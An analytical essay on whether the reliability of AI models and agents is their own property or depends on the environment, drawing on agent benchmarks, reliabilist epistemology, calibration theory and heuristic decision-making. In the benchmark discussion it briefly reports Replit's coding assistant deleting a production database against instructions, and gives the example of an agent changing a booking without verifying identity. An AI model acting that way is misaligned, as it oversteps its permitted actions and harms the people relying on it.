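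These results are good evidence that accuracy leaves out something users care about. They don't yet show that the missing part belongs to the agent rather than to the agent and its tasks together.

### Why they did not use the engineers' formula

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons for not applying the engineers' definition of reliability to agents.

They argue that failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, for example by changing the correct booking without checking the caller's identity. An agent also has no fixed operational profile, since it may encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers did not list. Its operating conditions keep changing as the surrounding software, the data and its users' habits change. Anyone who used the formula now would have to assume a fixed set of tasks, a fixed environment and a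 single notion of failure.

The researchers describe their measures as a first step. They want the field to eventually work out operating conditions and definitions of failure for agents, as safety standards do for other equipment. They compare the field today with early software engineering, when people counted defects before they had a theory of failure rates. A defender of the intrinsic view might argue that reliability doesn't seem to need a profile, since researchers can measure it even when nobody can write the profile down. But the researchers' objection is that this information is missing, not that it is unnecessary.

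### Cosmetic changes to a desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define reliability as the probability that every run of the same task succeeds. They ran each OSWorld task three times in an unchanged environment. For a second set of three, they combined the first of those runs with two new ones on desktops with cosmetic differences that did not change the task.

| Agent | Average run, unchanged | All three runs, unchanged | Average run, with changes | All three runs, with changes |
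|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 56.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was statistically significant. With the cosmetic changes, the number of tasks it solved on all three runs fell by a net 20. One run in each set of three still used the unchanged desktop, so altering the desktop in all three might have produced a larger drop.

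These results give some support to the intrinsic view. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, independently each time, it would succeed three times in a row on about 35% of them. It actually did so on 61.2%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, which it solved repeatedly, and the same is true of the other two agents. Each agent seems to have a fairly stable pattern of tasks that it can and can't do, as we would expect if reliability were a disposition of the agent.

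Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks on all three runs when the desktop kept its appearance, and 55.7% when it didn't. Either figure could be mistaken for the agent's own consistency. The wording of the task also mattered, and for GPT-5 it mattered far more than the desktop's appearance. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the conditions for success explicit, the share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5.

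### The argument from repeatable behaviour

The case for the intrinsic view can be put as an argument:

1. Researchers can measure some properties of a system, such as whether it gets the same result twice, without knowing where or how people will use it.
2. These properties predict how dependably the system will work in many different settings.
3. A property that one can measure without reference to a setting, and that predicts behaviour in many settings, belongs to the system itself.
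4. So at least part of a system's reliability belongs to the system itself.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton didn't need to know who would use GPT-5.5 to run it five times on the same question and measure its consistency. But the result can still depend on the computers the model runs on. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the runs still differed. Among the possible reasons, they list tiny rounding differences that depend on how many other requests the provider's computers are handling. Two identical copies of a model could therefore differ in consistency because one is on a busier server.

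The claim about prediction has mixed support. On GAIA, an agent's robustness to tool failures and changed formats was about the same for easy questions as for hard ones. Rabanser and colleagues infer from this that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its reasoning about particular tasks. This is the best evidence they offer for the intrinsic view. But most of these scores were close to the maximum of 1, so they couldn't vary much with difficulty or anything else.

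Consistency did vary with the tasks. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The other scores show that the 0.61 is for GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* page describes reliability profiles as "highly task-type dependent" and warns that scores from a single benchmark can mislead. The researchers used a different harness for each benchmark, which may also explain part of the difference. But a buyer who saw only the 0.84 would expect too much consistency on open-ended research questions like GAIA's.

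The researchers also match their measures to well-known failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database against instructions. They argue that testing the assistant's robustness to rewording and the severity of its errors could have revealed the danger. That is plausible, but they chose the matching measures after the failures had happened. Measuring agents first and then counting how often they fail in use would provide stronger evidence.

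A more basic problem with the third premise is that a property which predicts success across many settings may do so because those settings have a lot in common. A suitcase's weight, for example, predicts how hard it will be to lift in any airport, and a traveller can measure it without mentioning the Earth. By the premise's standard, the weight belongs to the suitcase alone. But the same suitcase would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon, and the traveller can leave out the Earth only because gravity is nearly the same at every airport.

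### Choosing a test means choosing an environment

Defenders of the relational view make this point against robustness scores in particular. Freiesleben and Grote note that people call a coffee machine robust without further detail, meaning that it works in a wide range of situations. But hardly anything stays stable under every possible change, so they want researchers to state the range.

The test of tool failures shows how much the choice of changes matters. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, and most agents lost almost no accuracy. In their published code, however, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so the agent would have to deal with an error in only about 2% of all calls. If 20% of calls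 had failed for good, the same agents might well have had different scores, and perhaps a different ranking.

The researchers also tested agents on reworded requests, using GPT-4o to write five versions of each in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers explain that an airline agent has few valid actions, so it has little room to go wrong. An agent on the open web that misreads a request slightly may start a completely different search and build on the mistake at every step. If so, an agent's robustness to rewording depends partly on how tightly the task constrains it.

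Averaging also reintroduces an operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues decline to average failures over a distribution of demands because no fixed one exists for agents, but their consistency score averages over a benchmark's tasks, weighting each equally. On τ-bench, each airline task makes up one twenty-sixth of the score, however often real passengers ask for that kind of help. An airline that gives its common requests more weight could get a different consistency score from the same runs.

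The objection succeeds against anyone who treats such a score as a fact about the agent alone, but it does not show that the agent contributes nothing. Freiesleben and Grote also say that a system can be robust even if nobody ever makes the changes in question, as long as it would stay stable if they did. On this view, robustness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and the changes specify which disposition it is.

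### A guarantee without frequencies

This suggests a better version of the intrinsic view. Instead of an average, its defenders can ask for a guarantee that covers a whole declared set of inputs. Let S be the set, and let p(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. Suppose that p(x) is at most ε for every input in S. Then for any distribution P over S,

Σ P(x) · p(x) ≤ ε · Σ P(x) = ε, summed over all inputs x in S.

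The probabilities P(x) add up to 1, so they drop out of the bound. If a lawyer and a programmer both keep to inputs in S, the failure probability will be at most ε for each of them, even if they use those inputs with very different frequencies. The exact failure probability still depends on the frequencies, as in the argument from two users, but the upper limit ε does not.

The guarantee also does well on the test of perfect duplicates. If a system fails on at most 1% of runs for every input in S, so does an exact copy of it, as long as S specifies everything that affects the result, including server load. Like the key's power to open any lock of a certain shape, the guarantee stays with the system when it is moved.

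The set S has not gone away, though. Suppose a share δ of a user's inputs falls outside S, where the system might always fail. Her failure rate could then be as high as

(1 − δ) · ε + δ.

With ε at 1%, that comes to 5.95% for a user with 5% of her inputs outside S and 20.8% for a user with 20% outside. How often each input within S occurs no longer matters, but the share of inputs outside S does, and that share depends on the user. For most models, enlarging S to cover everyone's inputs would bring in some on which the model nearly always fails, and ε would rise towards 1.

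The declared set S must also pair each input with its right answer. Otherwise a concept shift, which changes the right answers for the same inputs, could void the guarantee without any new kind of input appearing. Whether a hospital's cases belong to S therefore depends on the hospital as well as its records.

A guarantee of this kind is hard to get from testing. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the possible rewordings of a request, and a tester tries five at random. All five will succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a perfect result would be weak evidence that every rewording works. More tests would help, but a random sample can only support a claim about the failure rate over the distribution the tester drew from, and a user who words her requests differently may get a different rate. A programmer can read a simple calculator's code and prove that it ignores spaces, but nobody can yet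 provide a similar proof for every input a large language model might receive.

The buyer can still use a weaker guarantee. Suppose a supplier shows that a model answers at least 95% of billing questions correctly for every product, customer type and common style of writing on a published list. She can rely on that figure in another department without knowing the mix of customers there, if the questions within each entry on the list are like the ones the supplier tested. She would also have to check that the list covers the department's questions, and the supplier can't learn this by testing the model.

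## Which environment a claim of reliability refers to

A supplier can list the kinds of question its model answers well, but someone still has to decide whose questions the list should cover. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued over a similar choice for more than forty years. Process reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs. Nearly every process does well in some environments and badly in others, so they have to say in which environment it must succeed.

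### Perception in a demon's world

In the mid-1980s, Stewart Cohen and other philosophers argued against reliabilism using a case in which an evil demon gives everyone false perceptions of physical objects. The victims' experiences are exactly like ours, and they form beliefs from them just as we do. A victim who seems to see a tree believes there is one in front of her, but there is none. The case became known as the new evil demon problem, after the deceiver Descartes imagined in the seventeenth century.

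Perception is the same function f in both worlds. Its expected error R(f, P) is low when P describes our world and close to 1 when P describes the demon's. This is an extreme concept shift, because the inputs stay the same while nearly all the right answers change. Perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so simple reliabilism implies that the woman's belief is unjustified. Yet she has the same experience we would have and responds to it just as sensibly.

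Some philosophers accept that her belief is unjustified but defend her in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard is among those who call such beliefs blameless. Jack Lyons points out that her inferences are still conditionally reliable, meaning they would lead to mostly true conclusions from true premises. Timothy Williamson identifies evidence with knowledge, which implies that she has less evidence than we do because she knows less.

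On all of these replies, her perception is still unreliable in the world where she uses it. The feeling that she is doing well is about how she handles her experiences, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether there is a tree.

### The speaker's world or the subject's

Ernest Sosa proposed that "reliable" can refer to either of two worlds. Perception is reliable relative to our world, where the people judging the case live, but unreliable relative to the demon's world, where the woman lives. In 2002 Juan Comesaña applied this idea to language, arguing that the sentence "Her belief is justified" has two readings. It is true if the speaker means reliability in the speaker's own world and false if the speaker means reliability in the woman's. Philosophers call this view indexical reliabilism because it treats "reliable" a little like "here", which refers to different places depending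 on who says it.

The proposal explains a common confusion. Suppose people call a model reliable if it is right at least 75% of the time. A supplier who works with clinic 1 says model A is reliable because it is right on 91.5% of the scans there. A doctor in clinic 2 says it isn't, because it is right on only 67% of her scans. They seem to contradict each other, but they may agree about every figure.

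It is less helpful for deciding which of them to follow. The reading on which the woman's belief is reliable uses our world as the standard only because we live in it. By the same rule, an inhabitant of the demon's world could call our perception unreliable. Similarly, a true statement about clinic 1 doesn't help the doctor in clinic 2. The speaker can resolve the ambiguity by naming the clinic.

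In a later answer, from 1992, Alvin Goldman suggested that people decide what to call "justified" by consulting mental lists of processes with good and bad records in the actual world. Vision is on the approved list, so people call the woman's belief justified even after learning that vision fails in her world. This is plausible as psychology, and buyers may treat well-known models the same way, approving a model for its good record in one place and then trusting it in places where nobody has checked it.

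### Normal conditions

Other reliabilists judge a process by how reliably it works in normal conditions, regardless of where it is used. Normal conditions for vision don't include demons, so the woman's vision counts as reliable even though it misleads her every time.

Jarrett Leplin gives the strictest version. Instead of requiring a high share of true beliefs, he calls a process reliable if it would never produce or sustain a false belief under normal conditions. This resembles the supplier's guarantee, with the permitted failure rate ε set to zero and "normal conditions" replacing the declared set S. By this standard, neither A nor B is reliable unless something abnormal caused every one of its errors.

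Peter Graham ties the idea of normal conditions to function. He draws on a theory by Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, on which a thing's function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Normal conditions are then plausibly those in which the thing acquired its function. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the training data, since developers kept the version that did well on it. On this view, good light was normal for the eye-disease model that struggled in Thailand, so the model was reliable all along. Staff who had to send patients home ungraded might reasonably ask why the developers' lighting should count as normal and theirs should not.

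*How to Think about Reliability* (Alston, 1995) sets a more modest standard. A reliable process would yield mostly truths "over a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter". Alston thinks demanding success in every possible situation would be too much, because ordinary perception would fail that test even without a demon. Enough realistic replicas or holograms could fool a person with perfect eyesight. Alston says that whoever calls something reliable has a range of situations in mind, "at least implicitly", and that failures outside that range don't count against the claim. For example, a thermometer can be reliable even though it would give the wrong reading on the sun.

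Alston nevertheless treats reliability as a disposition. He says an atlas that nobody ever opens can be perfectly reliable, because its reliability depends on how it would do if people used it. This view is compatible with the need to specify an environment. The atlas has its disposition while it sits on the shelf, but a full description of that disposition includes the situations in which the atlas would succeed.

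The weak point is the word "typically". Alston admits that it draws no sharp boundary, and that cultural or technological change can move the boundary. He considers this vagueness appropriate for the concept. The vagueness may suit human eyesight, because people's surroundings have a lot in common, but it suits models less well. Rare cases are untypical in clinic 1 but make up 80% of the scans in clinic 2, and "we" could refer to the staff of either clinic.

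### Reliability in a named environment

Appealing to normal conditions helps with cases where hidden help makes someone's beliefs true. Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, adapts an example from Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese. A man called Temp reads the room temperature from a broken thermometer, while a guardian angel secretly adjusts the thermostat so that the room always matches the reading. His temperature beliefs are all true, but he seems lucky rather than rational. Beddor and Pavese take normal conditions to be those we would consider fair for performing and assessing a task. Secret help isn't fair, and without it the broken thermometer would mislead him.

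Dusi argues that fairness can't explain why some simple rules of thumb, such as deciding by the single most informative cue, are accurate in some environments and poor in others. Nobody has tampered with either kind of environment, so both are normal, and a theory that refers only to normal conditions can't distinguish them. The two clinics are another example. A referral centre full of rare cases is a normal place, but A is still wrong about a third of the scans there.

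He therefore adds the environment as a separate condition. On his view, a way of reasoning counts as rational in an environment E exactly when it yields mostly true beliefs there under normal conditions. A belief is rational in E exactly when it comes from such a way of reasoning. In the notation of expected error, the relevant success rate is

1 − R(f, P_E,N),

where P_E,N is the distribution of cases in E once we set aside the abnormal ones. The environment accounts for features that ordinarily help or hinder the process, and normality excludes demons and angels. If an angel secretly corrects someone who uses a rule of thumb in an environment that doesn't suit it, her true beliefs there are still not rational. If the angel helps her where the rule works anyway, they are.

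Dusi says that specifying the environment adds no new standard, since a process still has to produce mostly true beliefs, and only settles where it must do so. He also insists on an absolute level of success, so a strategy that is right 30% of the time is not rational even if its rival is right only 20% of the time. A hospital that picks the best model on the market could easily overlook that this model may still not be reliable enough.

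The proposal fits the evidence about models better than an appeal to normal conditions alone, but it leaves two boundaries unclear. One is between a feature of the environment and an abnormality. Suppose a faulty scanner ruins 10% of the scans in clinic 1, and A misreads all of the ruined ones. If the fault counts as abnormal, A's accuracy there is still 91.5%. If it counts as part of the environment, A's accuracy is 0.9 × 91.5%, or about 82.4%. A supplier would prefer to call the fault abnormal, but for someone deciding whether to depend on the model, a recurring fault belongs in the environment, because patients get diagnoses from both kinds of scan.

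The other boundary is between the environment and the thinker. Dusi counts the information available, the time pressure, the number of alternatives and the sample size as features of a reasoning environment, but says that the environment arises from these together with the reasoner's own memory and computing power. E therefore includes part of the system whose reliability we are assessing, so specifying E takes more than naming a place.

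Dusi leaves one old objection open. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. Nothing about Norman's conditions seems abnormal, so Dusi's theory counts his beliefs as rational, while BonJour thought they were unjustified. A clinic that installs a model without testing it could be in Norman's position. The model may be reliable there, although nobody at the clinic has any reason to think so.

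### The maple tree

Naming an environment leaves open how finely to describe it and how finely to describe the process. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the standard example comes from Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened once, and only a repeatable type of process can be right most of the time. But Smith's process belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which here is the window pane. People are fairly good at the first two and generally bad at the last.

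Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type. The rule must give plausible verdicts and must not covertly appeal to good evidence, since reliabilists set out to explain justification without it. Without such a rule, Conee and Feldman argue, reliabilism is like the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist decides which type was suitable after seeing the winner. They treat the range of situations as a separate question and borrow Alston's typical situations to answer it.

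Alston thought psychology could determine the relevant type of belief-forming process. Each belief comes from a function in the thinker's mind that turns features of experience into a belief, and on his view the relevant type is whatever that function does. Conee and Feldman reply that many functions are at work at once. For example, someone who boils a pot of water at sea level has boiled water at sea level, boiled water, and boiled a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically accurate.

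Developers know exactly which function a fixed model computes, but that does not settle this dispute. When A reads a common scan, it is computing both f, which covers every scan, and the part of f that covers only common scans, on which A is right 95% of the time. Even if we knew everything about the model's inner workings, we still would not know which scans to average over.

Very specific descriptions of a process also cause a problem, because they can't distinguish knowledge from superstition. Conee and Feldman show this with a case in which Smith and Jones both identify an elm from tiny notches on a leaf that only elms have. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones counts 54 notches, divides by six, and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If we describe each process only as going from that exact appearance to the belief that the tree is an elm, both are perfectly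 reliable wherever nothing else looks like that. A model that has learned a shortcut is similar to Jones. For example, a prostate-cancer model may have treated image quality as a sign of risk. A shortcut can work perfectly in one hospital and fail in the next, and a narrow description gives no hint of the failure.

Lyons (2019) offers the most developed answer from psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He identifies a process by its algorithm and its parameters, which are variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way. Smith's process would be something like recognising objects from a certain kind of retinal image, in certain light, with her attention spread in a certain way. The colour of her socks is not a parameter because it doesn't affect how she sees.

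This approach would separate A's common scans from its rare ones, and the figures of 95% and 60% would stay the same from clinic to clinic, which suits the dispositional view. But the rule would exclude the share of common cases, as it does the socks, because that share doesn't affect how A processes any single scan. The share still changes how often A is right by 24.5 percentage points. So Lyons's rule may identify the process correctly and still leave out what the two clinics most need to know.

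Goldman eventually questioned whether anyone needs a unique description of a process to judge its reliability. His example is Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots at the local gym. Her friend Henry can see that she has a fairly reliable way of shooting, even if he can't describe her grip or how she picks an angle. The example is a good reply to the view that people must describe a process before they can know it is reliable, and it helps with models, whose workings hardly anyone can describe. But all of Henry's evidence comes from one environment, the gym, so he would be guessing if he told a team that she would shoot as well outdoors in a strong wind.

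### All patients, or this patient today

If a process type is too broad, good and bad beliefs get the same rating, which Feldman called the No-Distinction Problem. If the type is so narrow that it has only one instance, the process is perfectly reliable when the belief is true and perfectly unreliable when it is false, which he called the Single Case Problem.

Model A is 91.5% accurate in clinic 1 and 67% accurate in clinic 2, while model B is 80% accurate in both. If the clinics read equal numbers of scans and a regulator asks how accurate A is on all patients, the answer is 79.25%, a figure that describes neither clinic. This average makes the choice between A and B seem unimportant, even though A is 11.5 points better in clinic 1 and 13 points worse in clinic 2.

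For one scan of one patient in clinic 2, A's answer is either right or wrong. "A is reliable for this patient" then means only that A got her diagnosis right. Nobody knows whether it did until a better test settles the diagnosis, and by then she no longer needs a claim about A's reliability.

Alston replies to the Single Case Problem that reliability concerns what would happen over a suitable range of cases, so a process that occurs only once can still be more or less reliable. But if A always gives the same answer to the same scan, running it again on this patient's scan yields nothing new. The cases have to differ in some way, perhaps in the angle of the scan or the age of the patient, and choosing how they differ means choosing an environment.

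James Beebe proposed a rule for stopping between the extremes. We start with a broad class and keep dividing it until no further division would change the success rate. For A, we would divide all scans into common and rare. If nothing else predicts A's errors, we would stop there, with success rates of 95% and 60%. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that such a rule either fails to pick a unique type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The second problem arises if we also divide the common scans into those that A reads correctly and those it misreads, because the success rates are then 100% and 0%. To prevent this, the rule must limit which divisions count.

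For a deployed model, it is sensible to use only distinctions that someone can draw before knowing the right answer. If clinic staff can tell common scans from rare ones in advance, they can send the common ones to A and the rare ones to B. Accuracy then rises to 93.5% in clinic 1 and 83% in clinic 2, higher than with either model alone. If staff can't tell the scans apart, the division still explains A's errors, but they can't use it to guide the treatment of any one patient.

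Finer descriptions also need more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 test scans are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. If a clinic divides the same scans equally among 50 groups, each group has only 20 scans, and the margin of error for each group grows to about 30 points. The clinic would have a more relevant but much less precise figure for each patient.

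On this view, the right description depends on what people can observe and what they want to decide. Conee and Feldman argue against every solution they consider, including those in which context determines the type. But they are criticizing a theory that must determine whether each belief is justified. A clinic choosing a model can use several descriptions at once, as long as it states which reliability figure goes with each description.

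### Over what period

A process can also become more or less reliable with time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so believing the forecast is a more reliable process now than it was then. To judge whether someone's belief about tomorrow's rain is justified, we could count how often forecasts are correct now, how often they have been correct up to now, or how often they are correct over some period around the present. Matthew Frise called this the temporality problem in 2018. He thinks that reliabilists can't solve it, while Jeffrey Tolly has argued that reasonable choices are available. The problem gave Dusi the idea for his own proposal, since he reasoned by analogy that if reliability can vary from one time to another, it can also vary from one place to another.

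Whether a deployed model counts as reliable can depend on the period over which its accuracy is measured. Suppose a hospital's alert system was right 95% of the time for 24 months and has been right 70% of the time for the two months since, with equal numbers of cases each month. Its accuracy is 93.1% over its whole history, 78.3% over the last three months, and 70% over the last two. A report that gave only the 93.1% figure would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that three in ten alerts are now wrong.

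Forecasting improved because forecasters changed their methods. The hospital's model may not have changed, in which case the fall in its reliability must come from the patients, the records or something else around it. A chatbot is more like the forecasts, since its provider can replace the model without changing the name. Someone who counts a chatbot's successes over two years may therefore be averaging over several different systems, so a reliability claim needs to give the model version as well as the dates.

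A short recent period is usually the best guide to the present, but it contains fewer cases, so the figure is less certain. Any choice of period still requires assuming that the next month will be like the months in the record.

### Assuming that the next place is similar

Philosophers of machine learning have addressed this assumption directly, some starting from the same concept of justification as the reliabilists. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, treats "what is reliable machine learning?" as a question about when people are justified in believing a model's output. Many proposals for answering it involve revealing how the model computed the output, but Durán instead defends a form of reliabilism.

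On that approach, a user's justification in a new place depends on whether the model is still reliable there. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that this always requires a human judgement. They distinguish two levels of induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones). The model generalises from its training data to new inputs, and its score on held-back data measures how well it does so. The people who deploy it separately predict that the target environment will be enough like the test data, and the model's score holds beyond the test only if they are right.

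A track record could support such a prediction. If a model's test score held up in 18 of the last 20 hospitals, people might estimate about a 90% chance that it will hold up in the next one. But this assumes that the next hospital is a random draw from the same population as the other 20. Spelda and Stritecky point out that the standard statistical guarantees need this kind of assumption, either that all the data come independently from one distribution or that their order makes no difference. Using those guarantees to show that new environments will resemble old ones would therefore be circular.

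They think the problem is worst in two situations. One is when models are used to learn about "elsewheres", their term for places or times too remote to observe directly. Astrophysicists and geoscientists use models to reconstruct these from sparse, noisy data. The other is when the environment contains adversaries, who are the closest thing to the evil demon that a deployed model is likely to face. These adversaries deliberately produce inputs that differ as much as possible from the training data.

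Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people can't justify calling these predictions reliable, and should aim for the best available predictions instead. They adopt a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose m different methods each predict how closely new environments will match old ones. After n rounds, Schurz's method averages their predictions, giving method i the weight

wᵢ = exp(η · sᵢ), with η = √(8 · ln m / (n + 1)),

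where sᵢ is the total success of method i so far. Methods that have done well quickly come to dominate the average. However the environments change, and given a suitable way of scoring predictions, the success rate of the average falls short of the best single method's by at most

1.78 · √(ln m / n).

With four methods, the shortfall is at most about 21 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.1 points after 10,000. The proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. But the bound only compares the average with the best available method. If that method is right 30% of the time, the average may be right no more often, and it would then fail to meet Dusi's requirement of an absolute level of success. Averaging also requires knowing which earlier predictions came true, and often nobody can check this for an elsewhere. Spelda and Stritecky accept that the justification has to change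 somewhat in such cases.

This circularity affects every prediction from experience, including the prediction that bread will be nourishing tomorrow. It gives no reason to treat all deployments as equally risky. A clinic that tests A on several hundred of its own recent scans still assumes that next month's patients will be similar, but that is a much smaller assumption than assuming that its patients resemble those of a hospital on another continent.

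### Reliability relative to a class of tests

Reliability can also be relative to something other than an environment. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, is "always relative to a class of tests". A test is a way to show that the model's stated confidence is wrong, and the paper presents it as a bet.

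*A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a closely related essay by Verma, explains the game. A forecaster who gives an event probability p offers to buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An opponent, the Sceptic, then chooses which bets to make. The forecaster's prices are inconsistent with each other if they let the Sceptic win whatever happens, as two different prices for the same ticket would. Consistent prices can still be bad, and the 2026 paper calls a forecaster externally coherent if a Sceptic with limited information can't exploit the forecaster.

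Suppose A attaches a confidence of 91.5% to every answer it gives in clinic 1. That is also its overall accuracy, so a Sceptic who can't tell the scans apart makes nothing on average. A Sceptic who can recognise rare scans can make money. A ticket on a rare scan costs 0.915 and is worth 0.60 on average, so the Sceptic sells it and gains an average of 0.315. A ticket on a common scan is worth 0.95 on average, so the Sceptic buys it and gains an average of 0.035. Over 1,000 scans, 100 of them rare, the expected winnings are 31.5 + 31.5 = 63. The model, the clinic and the patients are the same in both games, but the forecasts pass only if the tests exclude bets that depend on whether a scan is rare.

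A can defeat the better-informed Sceptic by giving 95% confidence on common scans and 60% on rare ones. This is an example of multi-calibration, which requires a model's confidence to be right within each of a declared set of groups as well as overall. These forecasts would also be correct in clinic 2, where the overall figure of 91.5% would be far too high. Passing the more demanding tests makes A's confidence less dependent on the mix of patients, although A still misreads just as many scans.

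However, the class of tests can't grow without limit. A Sceptic who knew in advance which scans A would misread could beat any price except 0 or 1, and the Single Case Problem would return. Someone therefore has to set bounds on the Sceptic's information, which is much the same choice as deciding how finely to describe the patients.

Verma adds that learning is relative to a hypothesis class, the set of functions from which a learning procedure picks its model. The usual aim is to do nearly as well as the best function in that set, which may itself perform poorly. If every function in the set uses only a patient's age, even the best one will miss most of what a scan shows.

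The 2026 paper concludes that reliability refers to the hypothesis class, the Sceptic and "the realized data", rather than to a true distribution P behind the data. This helps because in practice nobody knows P. But the realized data include only cases that have already occurred. If a new scanner reduced A's accuracy on rare scans from 60% to 40%, its record up to that day would not change, but the Sceptic would begin to win on the next rare patient.

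## How the structure of an environment makes a thinker reliable

A clinic can find out that a model reads 91.5% of its scans correctly without knowing why. Psychologists who study human judgement attribute people's accuracy to the fit between their way of judging and regularities in their surroundings, such as the tendency of big cities to have better football teams than small ones. If these psychologists are right, explaining why someone is reliable requires describing both her surroundings and her mind.

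### Simon's scissors

The economist Herbert Simon studied how people decide with limited time, memory and information. In a line from 1990 that Dusi quotes, he compared the structure of a task and the computing power of the person who faces it to the two blades of a pair of scissors. On this view, both shape rational behaviour, so it can't be explained by studying only one of them.

If accuracy depends on the environment, an experimenter who makes up the test items also makes up part of the result. Working from a similar idea in the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations from the daily life of the person they study, just as they sample people from a population. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe one of his attempts, in which an experimenter interrupted a woman during her day and asked what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. Brunswik admitted that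 these situations might not represent life perfectly, but he thought they varied more in size, distance, colour and background than any laboratory set could. Software engineers follow the same principle when they draw test runs at random from an operational profile.

### One good reason

Suppose someone has to say which of two West German cities has more inhabitants, and she doesn't know the figures. She can use cues, which are facts that tend to go with size, such as having a team in the top football league. The validity of a cue is

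v = C / (C + W),

where C is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, don't count. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, calculated that the football cue had a validity of 0.91 in 1988/89 among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. It would be no help in comparing Hyderabad with Islamabad.

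A valid cue can still leave someone guessing most of the time. If a cue distinguishes the cities in a share a of all pairs, and she guesses on the rest, her accuracy is a · v + (1 − a) · ½. With a validity of 0.91 and a share of 30%, that is only 62.3%. She needs more cues, and a way of combining them. One method is a rule of thumb called take-the-best, which has three steps:

1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
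2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks. If no cue separates the options, guess.
3. Choose the option that has that cue.

Gigerenzer and colleagues described a similar search for whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger. Neither city had a team in the top league or was a state capital, and their number-plate codes were equally long, so the search continued until it reached which city was the national capital. That was Bonn, which is also the correct answer.

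### When one reason is enough

Take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that distinguishes the options, which looks wasteful. The obvious alternative, weighted adding, gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues each option has, and chooses the option with the higher total. Suppose option A has only the best of three cues, while option B has the other two.

| Weights of the three cues | Total for A | Total for B | Weighted adding | Take-the-best |
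|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 | A | A |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | B | A |

The two methods agree on every pair of options if each weight is larger than all the later weights together:

wⱼ > Σ wₖ, summed over all cues k that come after j.

Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory, because no combination of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 are noncompensatory, but 1, 0.9, 0.8 are not, because 0.9 and 0.8 add up to more than 1.

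Some descriptions of weighted adding, including Dusi's, use the cues' validities as the weights. With three or more useful cues, those weights can never be noncompensatory, because any cue that beats guessing has a validity above 0.5, so any two add up to more than 1 and outweigh the best cue. If the cues' errors are independent, the ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, ln(v / (1 − v)). Validities of 90%, 75% and 63.4% then give weights in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/4, and validities of 90%, 87.8% and 85.3% give 1, 0.9, 0.8.

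From these figures we can calculate how often take-the-best is right when it picks A over B. When the weights fall steeply, the odds in favour of A are 9 to 5.2, so A is right about 63% of the time. When the weights are nearly equal, the odds are 9 to 41.9, so A is right only about 18% of the time. The rule and the pattern of cues are the same in both environments, which differ only in how informative the two weaker cues are.

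Take-the-best can even beat weighted adding when the weights are noncompensatory. The two methods then make the same choices only if the weights are known exactly. In practice people have to estimate weights from past cases, and a small sample can give badly wrong ones. Statisticians divide prediction error into bias, which more data would not remove, and variance, which comes from chance differences between samples. According to Dusi, both methods have the same bias in these environments, but take-the-best tends to have less variance. He also cites research by Şimşek that found noncompensatory structure to be very common in natural environments, and a study by Serwe and Frings in which a rule based only on recognising players' names predicted Wimbledon matches better than the experts and the official rankings did.

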